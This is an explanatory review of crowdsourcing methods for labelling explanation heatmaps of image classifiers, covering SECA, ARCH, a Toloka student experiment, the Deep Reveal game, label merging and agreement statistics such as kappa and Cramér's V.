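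The form hides the classifier's answer because seeing it could influence how annotators describe the highlighted part. This matters more when the classifier is wrong. If it calls a van an ambulance because of a red square on the door, an annotator who sees the word "ambulance" may well describe the square as a cross. Hiding the answer makes little difference with a clear photograph of an ambulance, since anyone can see what the vehicle is.

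### Boxes and automatic checks

Balayn and colleagues chose boxes over freehand outlines because crowd workers can draw them faster and more easily. A box around a diagonal stripe may contain mostly white metal, but this does little harm in SECA because the analysis uses only the words. If any box on a photograph is labelled "blue cross", the photograph counts as having a highlighted blue cross. The boxes still make annotators consider one area at a time, and they let researchers check what an unclear label refers to. A study that scores regions by IoU needs more careful drawing.

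The submit button stays disabled until the photograph has at least one box with both text fields filled in and the part named in a single word. Such checks can prevent many unusable annotations. In *Early Experiences with Crowdsourcing Airway Annotations in Chest CT* (2017), crowd workers had to draw two ellipses to mark an airway on a scan. They drew only one in 244 of 900 annotations, which made those annotations unusable, and the researchers suggested that the form should reject such answers.

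Checks can also distort the answers. Many parts have two-word names, and a form that accepts only one word may lead people to shorten "side window" to "window". Some labels in the thesis, such as "truck_cargo", replace the space with an underscore, but crowd workers are unlikely to think of that. Allowing short phrases would be simpler.

Requiring an attribute has a similar drawback. Ten people tried the form on 20 photographs in a pilot study, and their feedback included a complaint that attributes were hard to think of and a request for suggestions. Soilis responded by adding examples to the instructions. People who have to enter something will probably enter a colour, since almost everything has one. Colours may then dominate the labels even where shape or texture was more distinctive. An option such as "nothing particular" would reduce the pressure to name an attribute.

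### Why several people label each photograph

Balayn and colleagues grouped the photographs into tasks of ten and gave each task to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task took an average of 28 minutes. Most workers who finished in under 15 minutes described only one or two simple areas per photograph, while slower workers described an average of 2.8. SECA therefore discards labels from workers who spend less than a set minimum time on an image. Workers found the steps about equally difficult, rating each between 3.1 and 3.3 out of 5.

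Few workers described every highlighted area completely, but three people together notice more than one. Suppose each has a 60% chance of noticing the highlighted sky, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^3 = 0.936$$

How the researcher combines the answers matters too. For crowd workers, Soilis suggested keeping a label only if at least half of them gave it, which means two out of three. The chance that "sky" survives is then

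$$3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 + 0.6^3 = 0.648$$

Majority voting on annotators' labels is barely better than asking one person. It removes odd labels, but it also removes labels for things that only one attentive worker noticed. It is safer to keep every label and record how many people gave it.

People tend to overlook the same things, so the gain from using three workers is smaller than calculated. In the photographs of fish and lobsters, the few concepts the crowd never mentioned, such as lemons, were probably small background items.

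Crowdsourced studies often catch careless workers with hidden test questions that have known answers. Soilis considered these but found them hard to write because there is no agreed correct description of a heatmap. The suggested alternative was to show the same photograph twice in a batch and compare the two answers. This would catch workers who type at random, but not those who make the same mistake twice.

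### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Example | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Missed area | The annotator boxes the cross and ignores the highlighted sky | Much of the heatmap's brightness lies outside the boxes, or other annotators describe an area that this one left out |
| Box without matching text | Two boxes but one description, or "orange stripe" attached to the box around the cross | The numbers of boxes and descriptions differ, or the colour in the text is missing from the box |
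| Vague word | "Thing" or "side" | One word covers boxes with very different contents |
| Object instead of part | "Ambulance" for a highlighted cross | The label is the name of a class |
| Description that goes beyond the highlight | "Long hair" when only a few strands are bright | A property of the whole object is attached to a small box |

Missed areas are the most damaging, because SECA treats anything that annotators leave out as absent. If nobody mentions the sky, the photograph counts as evidence that the classifier managed without it. A researcher can look for missed areas by calculating how much of the heatmap the boxes cover:

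$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in B} M(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} M(i,j)}$$

Here $M(i,j)$ is the heatmap's value at a pixel and $B$ is the set of pixels inside at least one box. Suppose 60% of the brightness is on the cross, 25% on the stripe and 15% on the sky. An annotator who boxes only the cross gets 0.6, and one who adds the stripe gets 0.85. The second score is high even though the sky is still missing, so it helps to inspect what lies outside the boxes too. It also helps to check the size of the boxes, because a single box around the whole image would score 1.

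Labels that name the whole object can produce strong but uninformative results. Balayn and colleagues tested very coarse labels by replacing the names of all the parts of a lobster with "lobster". On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between this label and the class "lobster" was 0.95, the strongest result in the set, but it showed only that heatmaps of lobsters highlight lobsters. Separate labels for the parts showed that the claws mattered most.

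A wrong word does less harm if annotators use it consistently. In the thesis, the label for the body of a tench, a freshwater fish, is "trout_body". Because the same word appears for every tench, the error doesn't change the statistics. The 2021 paper lists "tench_body" with identical scores.

Soilis noticed that annotators described hair as "long" or "short" even when the heatmap highlighted only part of it. The classifier may have relied on length, or the annotators may have mentioned it only because they could see the rest of the hair. Adding more annotators would not show which explanation is right, since they would all see the same photograph.

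### The Toloka experiment

Five students at Delft University of Technology tested whether training or a more helpful form would improve the labels. Data Science Central's *Interpreting Image Classification Models via Crowdsourcing* describes their 2021 course project, which used SmoothGrad heatmaps of 11 kinds of bird. The students recruited workers on Toloka, another crowdsourcing platform, and compared four versions of the task. Each version had 74 images, and three workers labelled each heatmap.

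- **Baseline:** workers read instructions, drew boxes and typed descriptions.
- **Training:** workers first had to complete a set of practice tasks with at least 70% accuracy.
- **Easy tagging:** the form included a reference picture of a bird's body parts and checkboxes for colours. The text fields offered suggestions, but workers could still type their own words.
- **Training and easy tagging:** workers completed the practice tasks and then used the easier form.

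The students chose colour checkboxes because colour had been one of the most common attributes in their pilot study. Workers needed a secondary education, good English and a desktop or laptop computer. The students used a captcha and a filter for very fast answers, then checked the submissions by hand. They accepted a submission if it had at least one box and at least one part with an attribute, and if the numbers on the boxes matched those on the descriptions. These rules would not catch a wrong description, such as "brown beak" for a box around the tail.

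The students measured box accuracy by intersection over union (IoU). Completeness was the number of highlighted patches that workers annotated, divided by the number in a reference set. Description accuracy was the share of valid descriptions, averaged over the three workers. They measured variety by counting the distinct words for parts and the adjectives attached to each part.

The table gives the results with their p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect.

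| Measure | Training compared with baseline | Adding training to easy tagging | Easy tagging compared with the ordinary form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box overlap | Higher (p = 0.002) | No significant difference (p = 0.151) | Lower |
| Completeness | Higher (p = 0.001) | Not reported | Higher |
| Description accuracy | Higher (p = 0.001) | Not reported | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Variety of parts | No significant difference (p = 0.829) | No significant difference (p = 0.439) | Not reported |
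| Variety of attributes | Lower (p = 0.035) | No significant difference (p = 0.653) | Significant difference among trained workers (p = 0.043) |

Workers took three minutes on average in all four versions. The students concluded that training makes boxes and descriptions more accurate but workers less creative. They also concluded that shortcuts in a form can either reduce the work or make people careless.

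### What the experiment can support

The students do not seem to have published a fuller report, and they acknowledged several weaknesses in the design. They could not ensure that each worker used only one version, so practice or boredom could have carried over from one version to another. The versions with training also had few participants.

The 70% threshold also kept workers who failed the practice tasks out of the main task, so the trained group contained only people who were already good at it or learned quickly. Training may have taught them something, or it may only have removed the weakest workers. Either would help someone who wants better labels, but only teaching would justify writing longer lessons.

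The evidence that training reduces variety is especially weak. The students reported ten p-values. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result below 0.05. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005. The gains in overlap, completeness and accuracy from training are significant at that threshold, but the loss of variety (p = 0.035) is not. Training also made no significant difference to variety on the easy-tagging form.

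The lower box overlap with easy tagging is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. The students thought the likely cause was that the boxes on that form were all one colour. The reference picture may also have contributed, since someone who has just seen a diagram with the whole wing labelled may draw a box around the whole wing, even if the heatmap highlights only its tip.

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the checkbox format itself. Checkboxes prevent spelling errors, and a careless worker who ticks one of ten colours at random is far more likely to give a valid answer than one who types at random.

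Other studies suggest that extra help may improve labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) compared an interface for closely related categories, such as dog breeds, with a standard one that gave only a name, a description and a link to an image search. The specialised interface reduced errors from 28.5% to 23.8% and the time per image from 4.1 to 1.68 seconds. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested several standard ways of improving crowd work on a box-drawing task. The only one that helped was including questions with known answers and telling workers how they were doing as they worked. Refined versions of this method improved box accuracy by 7%. Both studies had correct answers to compare with, which often don't exist for descriptions of heatmaps.

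### Guided or free input

The main advantage of free text is that annotators can report things the researcher did not expect. If a classifier relies on a bird feeder, annotators who can only choose from a list of bird parts have to pick the nearest part of the bird or skip the area. The Toloka form reduced this problem by also allowing free answers, but clicking is easier than typing, so people may still choose a suggestion that roughly fits. Free text can also be more precise than a list the researcher would write. Some crowd workers in the SECA study distinguished a shark's dorsal fin from its caudal fin, where the trained annotators had written only "fin".

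When annotators describe highlighted parts in their own words, someone has to merge the different wordings afterwards. Some people also lack the words for what they see, especially shapes. Zeng (2021), in *Teaching You, Constructing Me*, adapted SECA for a platform that teaches people about birds, where users pick a description of the highlighted area from a list instead of typing one. A list suits features such as bill shape, which users of the platform had to label. Zeng found that explanations describing a bird's characteristics, or contrasting it with other species, could teach users to tell certain birds apart. This finding does not show how accurate the users' own labels were, or what they would do if the heatmap highlighted something not on the list.

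A drop in variety can be good or bad. If "tan", "chestnut" and "brownish" all become "brown", the labels are easier to count and little information is lost. If "striped" disappears because ticking "brown" is quicker, the researcher may miss the pattern that the classifier relies on. Counting adjectives, as the Toloka students did, cannot distinguish these cases. A researcher can tell them apart by counting colours separately from shapes, textures and patterns.

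Colours are the best candidates for a fixed list. When Balayn and colleagues merged the colours into seven main ones and grouped the textures broadly, their conclusions about the classifiers did not change, but they lost useful detail when they merged the names of parts. This suggests a mixed form in which annotators first type the part in their own words, then tick its colour and type any other attributes. If the form also offers names for parts, it should wait until the annotator has typed something, and it should save the original answer.

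Nobody seems to have tested such a guided form against the alternatives. A fair test would assign each worker at random to one version, keep the box colours the same, and change one feature at a time. It should also include classifiers that rely on something outside the bird, because the greatest risk of a guided form is that annotators stop mentioning such things. *Biased bird image dataset for the evaluation of explainability methods* (Balayn, 2023) provides suitable photographs of ten bird species with deliberate biases, along with heatmaps from one model and concept labels to compare with the workers' answers.

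## Asking closed questions about expected parts

To ask closed questions, the researcher first lists the parts that the classifier ought to use, such as the blue cross on an ambulance. Annotators then say whether each part appears in the photograph and whether the heatmap highlights it. If they instead describe the heatmap in their own words and nobody mentions the cross, the researcher can't easily tell whether the heatmap didn't highlight it, the annotators overlooked it, or the photograph didn't show one. Closed questions can separate these cases. They also make everyone answer in the same terms, so nobody has to merge "cross" with "plus sign" afterwards.

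A form with closed questions also needs an open question to catch cues that are not on the list. *A System for Model Diagnosis centered around Human Computation* (Nawar, 2023) describes ARCH, a system that uses both kinds of question.

### How ARCH works

ARCH works with combinations of concepts that should identify a class, such as "blue cross and orange stripe" for an ambulance. Each concept is a part with a colour, the only attribute that the system handles. A developer uploads photographs and their heatmaps, and workers then carry out up to six kinds of task:

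1. They list combinations that they expect for a class and give each a typicality value from 0 to 1. If several workers propose the same combination, ARCH averages their values.
2. They say whether each expected concept is in a given photograph. If it is, they draw a box around it, choosing the leftmost or topmost one if there are several.
3. They say whether the heatmap highlights that concept, fully or only partly, and box it again.
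4. They say whether the heatmap highlights anything that ARCH has not yet recorded.
5. If it does, they name and box the remaining concepts. ARCH keeps those that at least half of the workers propose.
6. They decide whether a newly found combination is relevant to the class. If most say yes, it joins the list of expected combinations with its own typicality value.

The main result is a satisfaction score for each expected combination $m$:

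$$\text{satisfaction}(m) = \frac{\text{photographs that contain } m \text{ and whose heatmap highlights all of it}}{\text{photographs that contain } m}$$

Suppose 40 of 50 ambulance photographs show both a blue cross and an orange stripe, and the heatmap highlights both in 10 of those 40. The satisfaction score is 10 / 40, or 25%. Asking about the photograph first keeps the ten photographs without both parts from counting against the classifier. The developer can also look through the counterexamples, where both parts are present but the heatmap doesn't highlight both.

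A high score alone does not show that a classifier relies only on the expected parts. A heatmap that covered the whole photograph would satisfy every expected combination while also highlighting the sky and the road. The answers about additional concepts therefore matter as much as the score.

The third task distinguishes full from partial highlights because a classifier may have learned only a piece of the expected part. ARCH can follow up with lower-level questions. For a kitchen, annotators might first answer a question about the fridge, then questions about its door and handle. This can multiply the number of tasks, so Nawar recommends starting with the larger parts.

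### What "typical" means

Nawar defines typicality as how likely a combination is to appear in a photograph of the class, but in discussing the results treats it more like how surely the combination identifies the class. Workers' highest-rated combinations for lobsters included "red body, red head and red leg", which matched none of the photographs. The high rating makes sense if typicality means how surely the combination identifies a lobster, since few photographs show every identifying part, but not if it means how often the combination appears.

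The difference matters most in the sixth task. Suppose the heatmaps of sharks keep highlighting blue water, and workers must say whether "blue water" is relevant to sharks. Water appears in most photographs of sharks, so they may reasonably say yes and give it a high value. ARCH would then add water to the list of things the classifier ought to use and count the bias as a success from then on. A safer question is "Should this be enough to tell a shark from the other animals?" The developer should also approve additions to the list and keep them separate from the original expectations.

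### Four ways to order the questions

ARCH offers four workflows, which differ in how many combinations workers check and when they stop:

| Workflow | How workers check a photograph |
|---|---|
| Per mechanism | They go through the expected combinations one at a time, checking the photograph and then the heatmap |
| Shortcut per mechanism | They do the same, but stop at the first combination that the heatmap highlights, starting with the most typical |
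| All concepts | They check every distinct concept in one task, and the software works out which combinations are present |
| Hybrid | They check every distinct concept in the photograph at once, then check combinations against the heatmap until one matches |

Nawar recommends starting with the "all concepts" workflow because it finished fastest in the tests. The choice of workflow made little difference to the results. On the fish photographs, the shortcut workflow ended with 58 expected combinations and the hybrid with 52, and the satisfaction scores were identical in all four workflows.

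Real workers might be less consistent than the program used in these tests, which answered the questions by looking up labels that skilled annotators had already given. The order of the questions could not affect the program's answers, but someone who has just confirmed four parts of a shark in the photograph may be more inclined to see them in the heatmap too. Nawar's finding that batches of 5 and 15 photographs gave similar results might also not hold for real workers, who, unlike a program, get tired.

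### The biases that ARCH found

Nawar tested ARCH on three classifiers, using 50 photographs per class. The first two had planted biases. The first distinguished tenches (which appeared against grass), sharks (in water) and lobsters (on restaurant plates). The second distinguished ten bird species, five of which Nawar tested. The third was a widely used scene classifier with no known biases.

On the fish photographs, the questions about additional concepts revealed the planted backgrounds. Heatmaps of sharks most often highlighted water, alone or with a fin or part of the head. For lobsters, they highlighted plates, food and sometimes diners' faces. The tench results were less obvious. The classifier had picked up grass and sky, but also people's hands and faces, usually together with part of the fish. Listing only the expected background would have missed the hands and faces.

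The satisfaction scores showed that the classifier had not ignored the animals altogether. For sharks, the score was 59% for "grey head", 55% for "grey body" and 28% for "grey fin and grey head". For lobsters, it was about 60% for "orange claw" but only 10% to 17% for "red antenna".

Longer combinations get lower scores partly because every concept has to be highlighted. If heatmaps highlighted the shark's head 59% of the time and, independently, its body 55% of the time, they would highlight both only 32% of the time. The bird results show a similar pattern. For downy woodpeckers, the four most typical combinations scored below 25%, while the next three scored above 53%. Nawar takes this as a sign that the biased classifier learned only some of a bird's identifying features. That is plausible, but a comparison with an unbiased classifier would show how much of the drop comes from the longer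 combinations. Scores for single parts would also help.

Partial highlights also changed the bird results. Some heatmaps covered only the back or belly where workers expected the whole body. At the coarser level, the classifier appeared to have learned the body, but answers to the finer questions showed that it had learned less. Other heatmaps highlighted only background, such as grey sky and green trees for the hairy woodpecker.

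Some of the scene classifier's results were less expected. It could recognise more than 100 kinds of scene, yet its heatmaps highlighted people or children in kindergartens, drawings in classrooms, beds or walls in hospital rooms, and pillows in dorm rooms. Relying on these cues could easily cause errors, since bedrooms also have beds and walls. The heatmaps also highlighted children in a few hospital rooms. Nawar suggests that the classifier may distinguish children in kindergartens from those in hospital rooms by some finer detail that people can't see. It may also rely on children together with something else in the room, a combination that labels for single parts would not show.

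The answers came from skilled annotators' labels, so these results show that ARCH can organise good answers into a useful report, but not that crowd workers would give good answers. The tests also covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so they leave out cases where a bad cue caused a wrong label.

The simulation also limits what can be learned from the tests about the lists. Nawar set the simulated experts to supply only 60% of the available combinations when asked for a list, so some of the growth in the lists was built in. During one session, the number of expected combinations grew from 22 to 28 for lobsters and from 14 to 19 for sharks, but these increases are not a reliable measure of how much people forget to list until they see photographs.

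### What it costs to make workers agree

For yes-no questions, ARCH keeps asking workers until enough of them agree. It measures agreement by the share of workers who gave the majority answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{yes}},\, n_{\text{no}})}{n_{\text{yes}} + n_{\text{no}}}$$

If four of five workers say that the heatmap highlights the cross, agreement is 0.8. The developer sets the agreement threshold for each kind of task, and ARCH stops at 250 workers if they never reach that threshold.

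Nawar simulated workers who gave the correct answer 70% or 80% of the time. Each task started with 3, 5, 7 or 9 workers, and the threshold ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. Nawar applied these thresholds only to the question of whether a concept was in the photograph. Higher thresholds required more workers, and at 0.9 every task reached the limit of 250, even when workers were right 80% of the time.

This happens because the majority share settles near the workers' accuracy. If each worker is right 80% of the time, about 80% of a large group will give the correct answer, and asking more people won't raise that to 90%. It is a little surprising that no task stopped early, since three such workers would all agree 52% of the time. Tasks that covered several concepts may explain this. If six questions all had to pass, the three workers would be unanimous on all of them only 2% of the time.

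The threshold also demands more agreement than a correct result needs. With nine workers who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is correct 98% of the time, but all nine agree only 13% of the time. A better rule would stop when one answer is ahead by a fixed number of votes. With a lead of three votes, the result would be correct with probability

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} = 0.985$$

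and the researcher would need about five workers per question on average. This assumes that workers make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on "yes" and "no" questions. Real workers may all be misled by the same blurry highlight.

### Agreement by chance

A more serious problem with the majority share is that careless workers can score well on it. Suppose two workers ignore the heatmaps and each answer "no" at random 90% of the time. They will both say "no" to 81% of the questions and both say "yes" to 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

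In ARCH, such workers can look more reliable than honest workers. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the system starts with three workers, then adds one at a time. Workers who answer "no" at random 90% of the time would reach the threshold by the fifth worker on 93% of questions. Honest workers who are right 80% of the time would do so on only 77%. This problem could not appear in Nawar's simulation because the simulated workers were equally likely to make a mistake whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no".

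Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement with the amount expected from people who answer at random but use "yes" and "no" as often as the annotators did. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which Gao and colleagues used:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = a_{\text{yes}}\,b_{\text{yes}} + a_{\text{no}}\,b_{\text{no}}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of questions on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The values $a_{\text{yes}}$ and $b_{\text{yes}}$ are the shares of questions to which each person answered "yes", and the "no" values work the same way. For the careless pair, both $p_o$ and $p_e$ are 0.82, so kappa is 0. The table compares them with two other pairs who each answered 100 questions:

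| Pair | Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "no" at random 90% of the time | 1 | 81 | 18 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Answer "yes" and "no" equally often | 41 | 41 | 18 | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Rarely answer "yes", but usually agree | 2 | 94 | 4 | 96% | 92% | 0.48 |

The first two pairs have the same raw agreement, but only the second pair's answers show that they were responding to the same thing. The third pair disagreed on only four questions, but they agreed on "yes" only twice, so there is little evidence that they could recognise a highlighted part. Kappa therefore needs care too, and it helps to report the counts with it.

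Kappa can't replace ARCH's stopping rule, because estimating how often each person says "yes" takes many questions. It works better as a check on a whole batch, and versions exist for more than two annotators. The check is especially important for biased classifiers, because their heatmaps often miss the expected parts and the correct answer is usually "no". Hidden test questions can help if some show a clearly highlighted part, because someone who answers "no" to everything will get those wrong.

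### Choosing descriptions while learning about birds

Closed questions can also ask annotators to choose a part's name from a list, as on the bird-learning platform based on SECA. In *Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models*, Zeng (2021) tested how accurately people could choose the names and whether doing so helped them learn to identify birds. In earlier interviews, one beginner had worried about not knowing what to write if the questions were too open.

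Sixteen people completed Zeng's online test, which used photographs of American and lesser goldfinches. They first saw the main differences between the species and some example photographs. After a short practice, they identified the birds in ten photographs. They then described highlighted areas in four others by choosing words for the body part and colour in each box. This task included a labelled diagram of a bird. Finally, they took a second identification test with ten new photographs. There were 20 questions in all.

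Participants named the body parts correctly more than 93% of the time on average. Accuracy was 95% and 94% on the two photographs that were easy for the classifier, and 92% and 93% on the two that were hard. The most common answer to every question was correct, which suggests that combining several beginners' answers can work well.

However, this was easier than labelling a heatmap. SECA's developers had already looked at the heatmaps and drawn the boxes, so participants didn't have to decide which areas mattered. Zeng also accepted nearby parts, such as "throat" or "belly" for a box on the breast, because some boxes were ambiguous. This is reasonable in a learning tool, but researchers studying a classifier might need to know whether it relied on the throat or the belly. Colours did not count towards the score, since people see and name them differently.

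Participants found colours harder than body parts. They struggled to choose between olive, tan and grey, or to pick one main colour for an area that had two. They also had trouble with small birds, boxes that covered several parts and birds in a different pose from the diagram. Allowing more than one part and colour per box would remove some of these problems.

The test did not show that labelling helped people learn. The average identification score rose from 6.63 to 7.56 out of 10, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Confidence fell from 2.44 to 2.19 out of 5, which was also not significant (p = 0.39). With 16 participants, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also had no comparison group, so even a clear improvement might have come from practice at identifying birds.

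Zeng then built a prototype that mixed lessons, identification questions and labelling. It introduced the American goldfinch's features and asked users to tell the bird apart from species the classifier confused with it. In between, users labelled a highlighted part and chose its colour, shape or pattern, with one question per screen. Three people tried the prototype and gave it an average usability score of 87.5 out of 100. Two found it engaging. The third was afraid of making mistakes and wanted less detail.

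All three participants misunderstood or forgot the instructions, especially about whether to describe only a pattern or also the colour behind it. Zeng suggests keeping the guidance visible on every screen and showing the bird diagram before the lesson. The participants said the repetition helped them learn or drew their attention to details, but Zeng did not measure how much they learned.

Teaching and labelling can also interfere with each other. Someone who has just learned that a black cap identifies a goldfinch may choose "cap" for a highlight that is mostly on the branch behind the bird. A study that needs unbiased labels could ask for the label before giving the lesson. It should also offer "something outside the bird" as an answer.

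### Guessing the class from the highlighted area

Another approach is to ask a closed question about the class and let people name the parts freely. *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues, 2024) does this with a web game called Deep Reveal. The game shows only the highlighted area of a photograph, and players guess the photograph's class from a random selection. They can reveal more of the image up to five times, losing points each time. After guessing, they type the features that helped them.

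Hiding the rest of the image discourages players from labelling the whole scene. If they could see an entire soccer pitch with one patch of grass highlighted, they might write "soccer field" instead of "grass". Bianchi and colleagues gave players no list of labels, because a list might lead them to report something they would not have seen otherwise.

The game collected labels for heatmaps from inside the classifier as well as from its final layer. The researchers took 50 correctly classified photographs from ten classes and examined the classifier's last nine convolutional layers. Software grouped the feature maps in each layer that responded to the same area and merged each group into one heatmap. It dropped groups that contributed little to the predicted class. This left 1,954 heatmaps, which the researchers shared among 210 players, most of them computer engineering students.

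Bianchi and colleagues ranked the labels for a heatmap by counting how often players gave each one and subtracting 0.1 for every hint those players had used. If only players who guessed the wrong class had given a label, it counted for a quarter as much. The hint penalty reduces the influence of players who needed to see more of the photograph, but the feature that helped them may still be outside the original highlight.

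Guessing also draws players' attention to distinctive features. In one heatmap of a church, the highlight was mostly on the sky, but players more often labelled the steeple and the cross. Players have no reason to mention the sky if it doesn't help identify a church, even if the classifier relies on it, so the game is poorly suited to finding backgrounds that a classifier has wrongly learned to use. Asking players "What is visible here?" before they guess, and saving the answer, would reduce this problem.

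Players gave the game a good usability score of 80.9 out of 100, but they found some images much harder than others and did not always know the names of the parts. In a separate survey, 165 people compared the finished explanations with those from other methods. They rated the labelled heatmaps as more informative than Grad-CAM (5.82 against 5.02 out of 7). Ratings for trustworthiness, usefulness, understandability and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

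The labels did reveal one unwanted cue. "Person" was among the top labels for tenches, and Bianchi and colleagues confirmed its effect with TCAV, which uses example images of a concept to test whether the concept affects the network's class score. ARCH had also found human hands and faces in the heatmaps of tenches, though for a different classifier. Both classifiers had learned from ImageNet photographs, which often show tenches held by the people who caught them.

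## Turning part and attribute labels into concept scores

Annotators who describe heatmaps in their own words may use "stripe", "stripes" and "band" to mean the same thing. SECA merges such words into concepts, then uses Cramér's V to score how strongly each concept is associated with the classifier's answers, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

### Merging different words for the same thing

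Balayn and colleagues did this merging, known as label reconciliation, with software:

1. A program removes spaces, converts the text to lower case and corrects the spelling.
2. FastText, a tool trained on large amounts of text, turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar numbers.
3. K-means clustering sorts the embeddings into $k$ groups, placing each word in the group with the nearest average.
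4. The word closest to a group's average becomes the name of the concept.

The researcher has to choose $k$. Balayn and colleagues used the silhouette score, which compares a word's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A negative score means the word is closer to another group than to its own. They looked for a $k$ that gave no negative scores and similar scores across the groups, and settled on 125 for the crowd workers' labels.

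Most of the groups made sense. For example, the software merged "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach". However, it grouped a lobster's "antenna" with words for network equipment, because FastText gives a word the same vector whatever the photograph shows. It also merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb", which loses detail, and split "boy head", "man head", "woman head" and "human head" across two groups.

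Merging by hand avoids the antenna mistake but involves arbitrary choices. Soilis had few enough variants, such as "cap" and "hat", to map them manually. Biswas (2022), in *CHIME*, describes a similar labelling framework with separate fields for an object, its colour and its shape. After an automatic spelling check, Biswas finished the cleaning by hand, changing "light green" to "green", "yellowgreen" to "yellow" and "greenyellow" to "green". Someone else might reasonably have chosen differently, so a study should publish its list of merged words. A sensible compromise is to have software propose the groups and a person check them against the annotators' boxes.

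### Open labels, then closed labels

Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019), in *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, organised the labels by hand and then had the annotator label everything again. They were labelling a network's feature maps, not heatmaps of single predictions. For each feature map, the annotator saw a folder of photographs that activated it strongly, with the responsible areas marked. The procedure had three steps:

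1. **Open annotation:** the annotator describes every feature map freely.
2. **Label organisation:** similar labels become one, a label that covers different things becomes several, and missing labels join the list.
3. **Closed annotation:** the annotator goes through the feature maps again and chooses all the labels that apply from the finished list.

The last two steps repeat until the labels are good enough. Allowing several labels per feature map matters because a single map can respond to unrelated things, such as fur and rubber tyres.

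This procedure would also suit heatmaps, because annotators who can see the lobster won't classify its antenna as network equipment. In the closed step, annotators also check every label on the list, whereas SECA treats anything its annotators don't mention as absent. The drawback is that people have to look at everything at least twice.

A finished list can still contain labels that fit badly. Two feature maps that helped to identify cassette players had the labels "rubber tires" and "rounded". Kuwajima and colleagues think the maps were responding to the two round speakers, but the crowd workers who checked the results struggled to connect the labels with the speakers.

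That check covered 320 photographs from 32 classes. For each photograph, 20 workers judged whether the listed labels matched it, and 20 judged whether an object with those labels would belong to the predicted class. On average, 75% agreed that the labels matched, and 70% agreed that the object would belong to the class. Kuwajima and colleagues didn't run the same check on the original open labels, so these figures don't show how much the reorganising helped.

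### The concept table

SECA next builds a table with one row per image and one column per concept. A cell contains 1 if annotators gave that label to any highlighted area in the image, and 0 otherwise:

| Image | Predicted class | Cross | Stripe | Blue | Orange | Blue cross | Orange stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambulance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Ambulance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
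| 3 | Van | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The van in the third row has a highlighted blue door, so it counts towards "blue" but not "blue cross". The table uses the predicted class, not the true one, because the aim is to explain the classifier's answers. *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* (2023) provides the photographs of ambulances and vans used in *What do You Mean?*, along with heatmaps and concept labels for building such a table.

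A table of ones and zeros gives a faint highlight the same weight as a bright one. Soilis tried replacing each 1 with the heatmap's average value inside the annotator's box. This barely changed the results for pedestrian photographs, where heatmap areas were either bright or dark, but it did change them for vehicles, whose heatmaps were noisier. Annotators labelled both a window and the side of the vehicle in 61% of ambulance images and 31% of van images, giving a V of 0.29. But the highlights were brighter in the van images, and the association was no longer significant with the weighted table. The weighted version needs carefully drawn boxes, and the statistic Soilis used with it works only for two classes.

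### Scoring one concept

Suppose the classifier predicts "ambulance" for 150 images and "van" for another 150. Annotators label a highlighted stripe in 90 of the ambulance images and 30 of the van images. If stripes had nothing to do with the predictions, we would expect the 120 images with stripes to divide equally:

| Predicted class | Stripe | No stripe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 90 (60 expected) | 60 (90 expected) | 150 |
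| Van | 30 (60 expected) | 120 (90 expected) | 150 |

The chi-square statistic adds up the differences between the observed counts $O_i$ and the expected counts $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i} = \frac{30^2}{60} + \frac{30^2}{90} + \frac{30^2}{60} + \frac{30^2}{90} = 50$$

With two classes, any value above 3.84 gives a p-value below 0.05, which is the threshold that SECA uses. A chi-square of 50 is far above it. However, chi-square grows with the number of images, so it doesn't measure how strong the association is. Cramér's V corrects for this:

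$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \cdot \min(r - 1,\, c - 1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{50}{300 \times 1}} = 0.41$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $r$ is the number of classes and $c$ is the number of values a concept can take. Since a concept is either present or absent, $c$ is 2 and the minimum is always 1.

Labelling and merging errors can change this score a great deal:

| What happens to the labels | Ambulances | Vans | V |
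|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators label every highlighted stripe | 90 | 30 | 0.41 |
| They miss half the stripes at random | 45 | 15 | 0.25 |
| They write "band" in half the images, and the software keeps the words apart | 45 for each word | 15 for each word | 0.25 for each word |
| They miss half the stripes on vans only | 90 | 15 | 0.52 |
| The software merges "stripe" with "lettering", which is on 30 other ambulances and 90 other vans | 120 | 120 | 0 |

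Random misses weaken the score even though stripes are still three times as common in ambulances. Uneven misses can strengthen it, and this could well happen because an annotator who can see that the vehicle is an ambulance may look harder for stripes. Balayn and colleagues expected the significance test to keep annotation errors out of the results. It removes many odd words, but it can't restore a concept that a bad merge has hidden, and all the misleading scores of 0.25 and 0.52 would pass the test.

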